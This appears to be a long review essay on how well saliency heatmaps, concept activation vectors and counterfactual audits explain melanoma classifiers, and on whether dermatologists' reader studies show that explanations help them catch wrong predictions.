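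Heatmaps can make a dermatologist more accurate without helping her tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a system correctly sorts 80 of 100 lesions into melanomas and naevi, and a dermatologist accepts 75% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. She gets 60 lesions right by agreeing and five by disagreeing, or 65 in all. If heatmaps persuade her to accept 85% of each, she gets 68 right by agreeing and three by disagreeing, or 71 in all. Her accuracy rises by six points, but she catches three of the system's 20 mistakes instead of five.

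### What readers saw in the dermoscopy studies

Chanda and colleagues ran a reader study with the classifier they had trained on dermatologists' annotations. 115 dermatologists, 33 of them still in training, and one nurse consultant finished the study. Of these 116 readers, 109 diagnosed the same 15 images three times, first alone, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation. The other seven took part only in the last two phases. At least two weeks separated the phases, and nobody told the readers that the images were the same.

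The explanation named the features that the classifier had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and graded the evidence for them. White polygons on the photograph marked where the classifier had found these features. The researchers made the polygons from the highest values in Grad-CAM maps. They chose not to show the heatmaps themselves because the dermatologists advising them complained that the colours hid the lesion and that they had to keep switching between two pictures.

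*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared the last two conditions again while tracking dermatologists' eye movements. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, and saw only the explanation with the highest classifier confidence. The preprint of the same title (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the text attributes a melanoma diagnosis to "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin", which are forms of streaks.

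The word "because" in that text may be too strong. In the first study, the criteria that the classifier detected did determine its diagnosis. The newer version has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, which lets it learn from images without annotations. It could therefore detect streaks and diagnose melanoma without basing the diagnosis on the streaks.

In both studies, readers learned a feature's name as well as its position. A plain Grad-CAM or kernel SHAP map doesn't name features, so neither study shows how such a map would affect readers. Chanda and colleagues attribute the first study's effects only to the combination of text and regions.

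### More agreement with right and wrong predictions

The first study gave these averages:

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the classifier's diagnosis alone raised dermatologists' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by less than one more, which could easily be chance (P = 0.34). In their account of the project, Chanda and colleagues write that this came "much to our surprise". But compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanations raised dermatologists' confidence by 12% and their trust by 18%.

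The explanations also made readers agree with the classifier more often. Assuming the classifier diagnosed 81% of the images correctly, as it did in its own test, agreement rose from roughly 80% to 82% for its correct diagnoses and by about five points for its wrong ones. The gap between the two, which reflects how well readers told correct diagnoses from wrong ones, therefore shrank from about 17 points to 14. The rise for wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, and the true gap may have widened. Still, these figures are not evidence that the explanations helped readers catch mistakes.

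Trust did not follow the classifier's certainty either. On a ten-point scale, it averaged 6.95 when the classifier had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had none. Trust depended much more on whether the classifier's diagnosis matched the reader's, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.80 when it did not. When both diagnoses were melanoma, readers also tended to trust the classifier slightly more if it listed features they had chosen in the first phase. Plausible reasons can evidently increase trust, but they can also accompany a wrong prediction.

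The effect may depend on experience. The group that rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone, and its accuracy fell the most with explanations. Regular users who also took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from the explanations. The second study found no link between the gain and years of experience, which is a different measure from dermoscopy use.

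### The gain of 2.8 points

In the eye-tracking study, explanations raised mean accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain was less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Among the 25 tested on site with a dedicated eye tracker, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the difference was not significant in a group this small.

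Everyone saw the diagnosis alone first and with an explanation at least two weeks later, so some of the gain might come from seeing the lesions a second time. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes a large memory effect unlikely, but a comparison group that saw the diagnosis alone both times would have tested for it directly. The study could also have included sham explanations, such as a plausible feature name with a polygon placed at random on the lesion. If these had raised accuracy as much, the content of the real explanations could not have been the reason for the gain.

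The published counts for the on-site group allow a rough check on whether the dermatologists caught more of the classifier's mistakes when they saw explanations. The 25 dermatologists in this group made 400 diagnoses in each phase. With explanations, they agreed with the classifier 355 times instead of 342, and they were right about 345 times instead of 336. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, they must have made a net 11 more agreements with correct predictions and two more with wrong ones. Accepting correct predictions more often is useful, but on these small numbers the explanations didn't help the dermatologists reject wrong ones.

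Agreeing more often with the classifier also helps dermatologists only when it is more accurate than they are. This one was 86.5% accurate on test images from the same collections as its training data, but only 76.9% accurate on images from a clinic that contributed no training data. The second figure is lower than the dermatologists' average in the study, so explanations that made them agree more often could reduce their accuracy at such a clinic.

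The eye tracking adds little on this point. With the plain diagnosis, readers' eyes made an average of 19.6 stops when they disagreed with the classifier and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 22.7 and 16.7, but the ratio between them remained about 1.4. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking cannot show why somebody looked at something.

### Studies of plain heatmaps

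A non-exhaustive search found no controlled study comparing how dermatologists diagnose dermoscopic images when given a plain Grad-CAM or kernel SHAP map and when given only the prediction. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found 26 papers from 2019 to 2024 on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seven used Grad-CAM, the most common image-based method. The only study they describe as assessing the impact on dermatologists is the first one by Chanda and colleagues. In the study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues, dermatologists graded the maps but did not use them to reach a diagnosis.

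The closest evidence comes from other specialties. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons used saliency maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over slightly noisy copies of an image. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. As in dermoscopy, most of the gain came from the prediction. Of the changes surgeons made to their decisions in response to the explanations, 31% were incorrect.

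Heatmaps do better in questionnaires. In another study from the same review, 97 participants from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 20 participants gave Grad-CAM at least three out of five for usefulness, although this counts the middle of the scale as a positive answer. Six gave it less, and their concerns included cognitive bias and inaccurate explanations. These ratings measure whether people like a map, and people can like a map that doesn't improve their decisions.

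None of these results separates correct from incorrect AI advice, but *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports both cases. Qualified radiographers were more accurate than students in both, though not significantly, so the study gives little evidence that professional experience protects against bad advice.

An experiment outside medicine comes closer to the comparison that dermoscopy research lacks. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* randomly assigned 328 students doing a personnel selection task to no advice, AI advice, or AI advice with a visual explanation. The researchers chose the explanation mainly to help people identify incorrect advice, but concluded that it did not reduce the harm from that advice. Students choosing job candidates are a weak guide to how dermatologists would respond, but the result is a reason to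 be cautious about assuming that a visual explanation will expose mistakes.

### The reason that the reader supplies

A heatmap shows only positions and their brightness, not which feature at a position affected the prediction. Suppose a classifier labels a lesion as melanoma, and the heatmap is bright over the lesion's lower left edge. A dermatologist who finds an irregular border there might conclude that the classifier used it, but that explanation is the dermatologist's own. The classifier may have responded to dark pigment in the same place, or to a hair crossing the edge.

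This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already expects. It happens easily here because the signs of melanoma are also common in other lesions. In the Brazilian series of small lesions, about 43% of the non-melanomas had irregular borders. Someone who looks for irregularity in a highlighted edge will therefore often find it, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

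Chanda and colleagues describe a similar case to explain why they added named features. They build on an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In their account of the project, they reduce it to two assumptions that people make about a saliency map, that the bright region contains a relevant feature and that the AI relied only on that feature. A dermatologist can check the first assumption by looking at the lesion, but not the second. Chanda and colleagues accept the bias toward making these assumptions when a developer is checking for spurious cues, but not when a doctor is making a diagnosis.

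Cino, Distante and colleagues (2025) apply Grad-CAM to skin lesions in *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and warn that the clinician still has to work out why a highlighted region matters. They expect finer heatmaps to help only slightly. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says heatmaps can create an "illusion of interpretability", a particular risk when the map agrees with clinical intuition. If so, dermatologists may question a prediction less when the map falls on the lesion than when it falls elsewhere.

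In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, some participants saw only an AI's prediction of a genetic syndrome from a facial photograph, while others also saw explanations that included saliency maps. For one person with Noonan syndrome, which the AI had identified correctly, the group with explanations improved more and was more confident. A medical expert suggested that the highlighting around the eyes had emphasised their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. The slant was the expert's interpretation, and the map doesn't show whether the AI used it, but pointing clinicians to that area may well have helped them.

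### Can a map help someone notice a mistake?

A heatmap may draw attention to a sign that a doctor has overlooked. For example, medical students benefited from a finding about a network's attention, which taught them to look for sun damage around actinic keratoses. A heatmap can also reveal an error if its brightest spot is on a ruler.

Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations help clinicians judge a system's recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations from a decision support system. Explanations improved their overall performance, which the researchers defined as agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The study tested the relevant ability, but the explanations were not necessarily heatmaps. Also, if most of the recommendations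 are correct, the overall score can rise just because clinicians agree more often. Separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations would show whether this happened.

Clinicians' trust appropriately matched the AI's competence in 11 of the reviewed studies, but the review also links three of these, including the same study, to over-reliance, automation bias (deferring to a machine) or confirmation bias. It found these problems particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or when clinicians were short of time.

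A dermatologist can use a heatmap to spot a wrong prediction only if heatmaps look different when the prediction is wrong. In Nunnari and colleagues' study, the heatmap's overlap with dermoscopic structures only weakly distinguished missed melanomas from recognised ones, and did so for only one of the two networks.

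## What evidence can show which features a classifier uses?

A dermatologist looking at a heatmap has to guess which feature of the bright area affected the prediction, but a researcher with access to the classifier can test named features directly. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The first attributes a prediction to concepts, such as irregular streaks, rather than to pixels or regions. The second makes counterfactual images, which show how a photograph would have to differ for the classifier to give a different output.

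### Concept activation vectors

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, used concept activation vectors (CAVs) to test a classifier. To find the vector for irregular streaks, a researcher runs two groups of photographs through the network, one with streaks and one without, and records the activations of a chosen layer. A second, linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to this second classifier's boundary, pointing towards the photographs with streaks.

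The researcher then takes photographs of melanomas and computes, for each photograph $x$, how fast the melanoma score $y$ rises when the activations $a$ move slightly in the direction of the CAV $v$:

$$S(x)=\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\cdot v$$

If a layer had only two activations, with gradients of 2 and −1 and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), $S(x)$ would be 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so a small step towards "streaks" would raise the melanoma score. The TCAV score (testing with CAVs) is the share of melanomas for which $S(x)$ is positive, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect, so it would be 0.9 if $S(x)$ were 0.01 for 90 melanomas and −5 for another ten.

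Lucieri and colleagues applied the method to an Inception v4 network that a Brazilian group had built for the 2017 ISIC challenge. The network sorts lesions into melanomas, naevi and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths. The expert labels came from 823 photographs in the Derm7pt collection and 200 in PH². The researchers trained each CAV 20 times and compared the scores with those of 50 vectors trained on random labels.

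The results matched dermatology textbooks. On Derm7pt, atypical networks, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and blue-whitish veil counted towards melanoma and against naevus. Typical networks and the regular forms of the other structures counted towards naevus. On PH², asymmetry and the presence of three or more colours, which a heatmap cannot show, counted towards melanoma.

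But the same results could arise if the network did not use streaks. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, so the photographs with streaks probably include a larger share of melanomas than those without. The linear classifier can then separate the groups partly by other features common in melanomas, such as dark pigment. The CAV would point partly towards "melanoma", and a step in that direction would raise the melanoma score for reasons unrelated to streaks. Comparing with random labels can't rule this out, because random labels have no connection to the diagnosis. Lucieri and colleagues balanced the number of photographs with and without each structure, but they don't report balancing the diagnoses.

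DeGrave decided against using TCAV at all. One of his reasons was that it assumes the network represents each concept as a single direction.

### When a concept is only correlated

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how often such correlations mislead. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into between 10% and 90% of the melanoma photographs in the ISIC 2019 collection and trained a VGG16 network at each of nine percentages. They also trained a clean network on photographs without it. As the percentage of melanomas with the lens increased, the share of the networks' accuracy that depended on the lens rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

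The clean network could not have learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma. Rane and colleagues tested it on photographs in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The CAV scores for the lens stayed high at every correlation. A linear probe, which measures only how well a concept can be read from a layer, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and this share rose with the correlation. In a second test, with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, the classic CAV score varied between 0.5% and 11% across sets of photographs.

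Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder. When two concepts overlap, it assigns their shared variation to the stronger one. In these tests, ICON attributed less than 1% each to the lens and the timestamp. For the networks that had learned the shortcut, the lens's importance rose with the strength of the shortcut, up to 43% at the final output.

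These are good results for finding shortcuts, although they come from the method's inventors. The test used artefacts, and ICON may be less suitable for dermoscopic structures. An atypical network is a sign of melanoma, so it overlaps with the diagnosis, and ICON could attribute most of their shared variation to the diagnosis. A classifier that correctly used atypical networks might then seem not to use them. ICON also can't find a concept that nobody has labelled, though a large unexplained remainder is a warning that something may be missing. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests, because it measures correlations without changing anything in the photograph.

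### Changing the photograph

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint. Two classifiers came from academic research, two came from smartphone apps, and one was modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to redraw a photograph so that it stayed realistic and similar to the original but got a different prediction. Each photograph gave a pair of images, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. They also changed an earlier version of the technique so that the generator would alter only features that affected the classifier's output.

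Two dermatologists, who did not know which classifier was involved, then examined thousands of pairs and noted how the images differed. Because they were trained to recognise features such as an atypical network or a blue-whitish veil, they could name what had changed as well as where.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, on both dermoscopic and ordinary photographs, and it appeared in most pairs. It counted towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist, except when ModelDerm, one of the academic classifiers, was tested on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. Three of the classifiers also used atypical pigment networks in dermoscopic images, and the competition-style classifier used blue-whitish veil more than the others.

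The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. More visible skin grooves counted towards "benign" for two of them. One of these, the app Scanoma, misclassified a benign lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked grooves. Hair usually counted towards "benign" in dermoscopic images but could count towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma if many of the melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin.

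The dermatologists' notes suggested that pinker images moved some classifiers' outputs towards "benign" and others' towards "malignant". DeGrave and colleagues checked this without the generator by shifting the colour of 20,260 ISIC photographs, and the outputs moved in the suggested directions. Pinker photographs moved the output of DeepDerm, an academic classifier, towards "benign" and that of Scanoma towards "malignant". The pinkness usually covered the whole image, so it probably reflects lighting or camera settings. If so, a hospital's diagnoses could change when it changes its camera.

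DeGrave and colleagues think that saliency maps would probably have missed most of these features, including dark pigmentation and the number of colours. They didn't test this, but their reasoning is sound for features that overlap or extend across the image, like the red hue that Dreyer and colleagues found.

The audit shows which features tend to differ within a pair, but it does not measure how much each one affects the classifier. A feature can appear in many pairs because it has a strong effect, because it is present in many photographs, or because the generator can draw it easily. Dermatologists can also overlook a subtle change that has a large effect, and one pair may differ in several ways at once. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to change one feature at a time, but colour was the only one they could reliably change alone. They could not, for example, add an atypical network without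 changing anything else. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

### Seven knobs and a failed test

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried to change one structure at a time, then tested whether their audit gave correct answers. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, on dermoscopic photographs from the ISIC 2020 collection. They guide the model with seven numbers, which they call knobs, one for each structure on the seven-point checklist. To test a classifier, they turn one knob from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six and the starting noise fixed, and record the change in the classifier's raw melanoma score.

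A separate network, trained on experts' labels, scored the generated images for each structure. Only four knobs raised the score for their own structure more than any other knob did: pigment network, vascular structures, regression structures and pigmentation (listed as blotches in the checklist). Even these four changed other structures. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-whitish veil score by 7.2. If turning a knob changes a melanoma classifier's output, the classifier is therefore responding to everything the knob changes in the image.

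To test whether the audit could be trusted, Rahman and colleagues trained control classifiers to detect one structure each instead of melanoma, so they knew which feature each one should rely on. If a network has learned to detect pigmentation, for example, the pigmentation knob should move its score the most. They wrote a pass rule into their code before the first run. Each control's own knob had to have the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of four sets of starting images. For a network trained on shuffled melanoma labels, the largest effect had to be below a quarter of the median for real melanoma classifiers.

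The audit failed this rule because the control for blue-whitish veil failed in all four sets, although the control for pigmentation passed. The veil control's score rose by 4.9 when Rahman and colleagues increased either vascular structures or pigmentation, but by only 1.2 when they increased the veil.

The main fault was in the control. Rahman and colleagues had trained it to separate the quarter of photographs with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest. These labels came from another network, and only 41 of 33,126 photographs had a veil label of 0.5 or more. The two groups therefore differed little in veil (0.33 standard deviations) and much more in vascular structures (1.22). The control had probably learned to detect mostly vessels, in which case the audit's result was correct.

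### Matched controls

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for the four usable knobs. They paired each photograph that had a high label for a structure with one that had a low label for it and the same melanoma label. The photographs in each pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target structure and by no more than 0.16 in any of the other six. For each of the four structures, they trained three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer, which made 16 controls.

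They also tested other methods on the same controls, including their own version of TCAV, the version in Captum, a standard software package, and an ordinary regression of the classifier's score on the concept scores of real photographs. The labels for the first set of controls in the table came from the same network that had guided the generator, so the second set used labels from the separate judging network.

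| Method | First set of controls | Second set of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Turning knobs | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, own version | 11 of 16 | Not tested |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

The 16 passes out of 16 are weaker evidence than they sound, because the four controls for each structure share the same training pairs. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat those four as replicates of one test. By that count, the audit has passed for four structures, but only three of them with both sets of labels. Regression structures, the exception, had too few matched pairs in the second set.

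TCAV failed on all four transformers and on one ResNet-50. This is partly because the gradient at a standard ResNet-50's last convolutional layer is the same for every photograph, as it is for Grad-CAM. $S(x)$ is then also the same for every photograph, so each TCAV score at that layer must be exactly 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues used a different pass rule for TCAV and tested only a few layers, so the comparison is evidence against these versions of TCAV but not against every use of concept vectors.

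The regression also found every target, but its second result is circular because its inputs were the same scores that defined the controls. The first result is little evidence of how well regression would work on a melanoma classifier, because correlation between structures makes regression results misleading, and matching removes most of that correlation. On the real melanoma classifiers, the regression results were nearly the opposite of those from the knobs, with vascular structures as the most important and regression structures counting against melanoma. A method can therefore pass known-answer tests and still be wrong about real classifiers if the tests are easier than the real task.

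### Networks that learned nothing about melanoma

The first shuffled-label network's largest effect had been only 2% of the median for the melanoma classifiers, under the 25% limit that the rule set for it. But its outputs hardly varied from one photograph to another. When Rahman and colleagues divided each network's effects by the standard deviation of its scores on real photographs, the figure rose to 47%, which is over the limit.

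They therefore trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels, for a total of 18. Eleven responded more to pigmentation than to any other feature they varied, although none had learned which lesions were melanomas. Under the rule for matched controls, four of them would have qualified as pigmentation detectors. The statistical test also gave significant positive effects in 13% of cases, because it used generated images rather than networks as the independent units.

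A strong response to pigmentation is good evidence that melanoma classifiers have learned something about melanoma only if they respond more strongly than networks trained on shuffled labels. A shuffled-label network that was pretrained on everyday photographs learns only noise about skin, but it may still respond most to a dark blotch because the blotch is a large visible change.

Rahman and colleagues first tested six classifiers trained on ISIC 2020. Adjusting the pigmentation control raised their scores by 1.01 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.23 for networks trained on shuffled labels. For five of the six classifiers, the increase exceeded 0.88 standard deviations, the 95th percentile for the shuffled-label networks. With only 18 such networks, the smallest possible tail probability is 1 in 19, or 0.053, so this comparison can't reach the usual 5% threshold however large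 the effect is.

The effect also persisted after retraining. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 ISIC 2020 classifiers that Rahman and colleagues trained, by 3.12 on average. That increase multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 23, which would raise an output of 5% to about 54%. The score also rose in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by 4.01 on average.

Regression structures raised the score of the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers by 2.17, but only one of six classifiers clearly showed this effect on HAM10000. The pigment network knob had almost no effect on the ISIC 2020 classifiers (0.05). They may not use this feature, which is one of the checklist's major criteria, or the knob may not have drawn the atypical networks that concern dermatologists. When Rahman and colleagues checked their judging network on PH², it could barely tell atypical pigment networks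 from typical ones (AUC 0.58), and no dermatologist examined the generated images.

### What the pigmentation result means

The most serious limit is that the pigmentation knob also changes other features, including veil and average colour. Rahman and colleagues tried to separate these effects in an analysis they planned only after seeing the results. The change in veil accounted for 3% to 18% of the pigmentation effect in the six classifiers. The changes in pigmentation itself and in average colour contributed about equally. But all the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the scores, so most of what affected the scores is still unidentified.

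In 31 of the generated sequences, pigmentation rose more than any other structure, and the melanoma score still went up in all six classifiers. This supports the main finding, though it can't rule out a role for features that the judging network doesn't measure.

Unwanted changes to an image can hide a feature's effect as well as create a false one. Strengthening vascular structures raised the ISIC 2020 classifiers' scores by only 0.29, but the same adjustment also weakened other structures, which lowered the scores. In a further analysis, the vascular change alone contributed between 0.40 and 1.25.

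The images were also small, at 128 by 128 pixels. If one shows 12 mm of skin, each pixel covers almost 0.1 mm, so few fine lines would be visible. The generator had trained on all the ISIC 2020 melanomas, including those in the classifiers' test set. Both concept networks trained on Derm7pt, where 30% of photographs have the same seven checklist values as a photograph with a different diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues fixed each main rule before the run that tested it, but they designed the matched controls after the first audit failed and did not register any rule externally.

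Even so, the finding agrees with that of DeGrave and colleagues, who used a different kind of generator, different classifiers and dermatologists' judgement. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that melanoma classifiers respond to the lesion's pigmentation. Pigmentation is a clinically sensible cue, but it is less specific than the irregular borders that Bhagat, for example, read into heatmaps. The classifiers also depend on colour. Changing only the overall colour of Rahman and colleagues' generated images moved the classifiers' scores by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

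### Giving saliency maps the same test

Rahman and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or kernel SHAP. They note that known-answer tests of explanations have so far relied on planted artificial signals, such as the artefacts that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used for saliency maps. None of the studies described above tested either method on classifiers known to rely on a particular dermoscopic structure.

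Such a test would need photographs with outlined structures. It is feasible because the collection that Nunnari and colleagues used has outlines of both pigment networks and globules. Researchers could train one control to detect pigment networks and another to detect globules, matching the training photographs on the other structures, on diagnosis and preferably on colour. They would then take lesions that contain both structures and compare the two controls' maps of each one.

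Let $J_N$ be a map's Jaccard index with the pigment network and $J_G$ its index with the globules. The test score for a lesion could be

$$\big(J_N-J_G\big)_{\text{network control}}-\big(J_N-J_G\big)_{\text{globule control}}$$

In the earlier example, the lesion fills 30% of the photograph and the pigment network fills 10%. If globules fill 3% and both maps cover exactly the lesion, each map has a $J_N$ of 0.33 and a $J_G$ of 0.10, and the test score is zero. Covering the lesion therefore does not raise the score, and neither does the larger area of the pigment network. A positive score means that the map shifts towards the structure each control learned to detect.

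Networks trained on shuffled labels would show how large a score can arise by chance. The test would need many such networks, because the single one that Rahman and colleagues used gave a misleading answer. The researchers would also have to fix the pass mark beforehand, as well as the threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted and, for kernel SHAP, the superpixels, the number of samples and the fill for masked superpixels. Otherwise they could keep adjusting these choices until the maps passed.

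Grad-CAM might well fail this test because its cells are larger than many globules. Failure would show that its maps can't support a claim about globules, but it wouldn't prove that they are unfaithful. A pass would also need careful interpretation. Knowing what a control network was trained to detect doesn't reveal how it does so, and the one trained on globules might use something that usually accompanies them. A melanoma classifier also combines many cues, which makes its maps harder to read than those of a network trained to find one structure.

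## Does clinical use require an explanation of each prediction?

Better tests could show what a saliency map reveals about a classifier, but they would not settle whether a clinician needs the map. Doctors act on blood tests every day without knowing why a sample gave a particular number. Writers on medical AI disagree about whether doctors may treat a classifier the same way. Some want reasons that a clinician can check, some want proof that the system works, and some want systems that people can understand without a separate explanation.

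### Reasons a clinician can check

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that leaving explanations out of clinical decision support threatens core values of medicine. They use a comparison with laboratory tests to distinguish two levels of explanation. A general explanation covers how a system reaches its conclusions, such as which inputs affect them most. Laboratory tests have one, because we know the chemical reactions behind them. An individual explanation covers which features affected one patient's result, which laboratory tests don't offer but AI systems often can. They think a general explanation may be enough for some uses, depending on the risk, while others will regularly need an individual one.

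Amann and colleagues argue for explanations mainly because even a well-validated system makes mistakes. Some are random, and others are systematic, as when a patient differs from the people in the training data. When a clinician disagrees with the system, a probability alone gives her nothing to examine. If she can see that the system relied on something medically irrelevant, she has grounds to overrule it. They concede that this works mostly for systematic errors. They also worry that doctors who can't question an opaque system will follow it to protect themselves from blame.

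Suppose a dermatologist thinks a lesion is a naevus, but the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 93% and the heatmap covers the lesion. The map does not identify any feature that she could confirm or dispute, so it does not help resolve the disagreement. Such a map is an insufficient reason by Amann and colleagues' standard. An explanation that named a structure and gave its position would come closer to meeting that standard, although the reader studies of such explanations did not show that they helped dermatologists reject wrong predictions.

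The argument also assumes that the explanation is correct. Amann and colleagues write about laying open a system's inner workings, but neither Grad-CAM nor kernel SHAP does this. A clinician who relies on an unfaithful map may overrule a correct prediction. Amann and colleagues also say that physicians will rarely have time to analyse why they disagree with a system. They present this as a drawback of systems that show only a result, but it is also a problem for any explanation that takes effort to check.

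One argument for explaining predictions concerns informed consent. A patient deciding whether to have a mole removed may ask why, and Amann and colleagues think a doctor who followed an opaque system could not give a proper answer. Better explanations may not solve this problem. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

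### Proof that the classifier works

The opposing view is that clinicians need good evidence that a tool works but don't need to know how it works. Much of medicine is already practised this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more breast tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Defenders of this view add that a doctor's own judgement is partly opaque, and that the reasons people give for a decision afterwards may not be the ones that led to it.

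Some had hoped that explanations would create trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients. Better methods might, but the evidence on Grad-CAM and kernel SHAP in dermoscopy mostly supports the paper's argument.

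On this view, a lesion-centred map is unnecessary. It could even be harmful if it raises clinicians' confidence much more than their accuracy, as the explanations did in Chanda and colleagues' first study.

Justifying a classifier without heatmaps is no easier, though. The classifier would need a stated task, just as a drug has approved uses. It would also need tests on images from several clinics, a prospective comparison with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients, and checks after installation. An accuracy figure from held-out HAM10000 images falls far short of these requirements. Most of the melanoma papers that rely on heatmaps would have a weaker case without them, because they offer clinicians little else.

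Amann and colleagues reply that doctors rely on treatments known only from experience, but that this is "no excuse to forego explanations" where explanations are possible. They think recent progress in explaining AI models creates a duty to reduce opacity. The strength of this argument depends on how good the explanations are. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend the field against critics who doubt its reliability and object to including it in guidelines and standards.

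A more serious problem with the comparison to drugs is that a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a classifier's input changes with the camera, the lighting and the photographer's habits. Overall accuracy can hide the effect of these changes. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of lesions photographed with familiar dermatoscopes but only half of those photographed with an unfamiliar one, and that 20 of the 1,000 lesions in a trial fall into the second group. Its overall accuracy would be 94.1%. The margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so nobody would notice the problem from the overall accuracy.

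Winkler and colleagues found that a classifier certified as a medical device had trouble with ink on the skin. They discovered this by testing its performance, without using explanations, but they first had to think of testing ink. Feature-level audits can suggest more things to test, for example by showing that a classifier responds to pinkness or hair. Explanations would then be used before the classifier reached a clinic, and patients' doctors would not have to interpret them.

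Some philosophers reply instead that what matters is how well the doctor and the system perform together. Suppose an opaque system is right about 85 of 100 lesions and doctors always follow it. An interpretable system is right about only 80, but doctors catch nine of its 20 mistakes and wrongly reject two of its correct answers, so they end up with 87 correct diagnoses. A less accurate system could therefore be better for patients if its reasons helped doctors spot mistakes. A trial of the two systems in use would settle whether they do, without anyone having to agree on the value of explanations.

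### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) wants people to build models whose reasoning is readable from the start, rather than choose between opaque models with and without explanations. She argues that an explanation that matched a model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases and users can't tell which, they can't rely on it in the others.

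This is slightly overstated for saliency maps. Grad-CAM's cell values for a standard ResNet are exact before the ReLU, but they leave out nearly everything a clinician would want to know.

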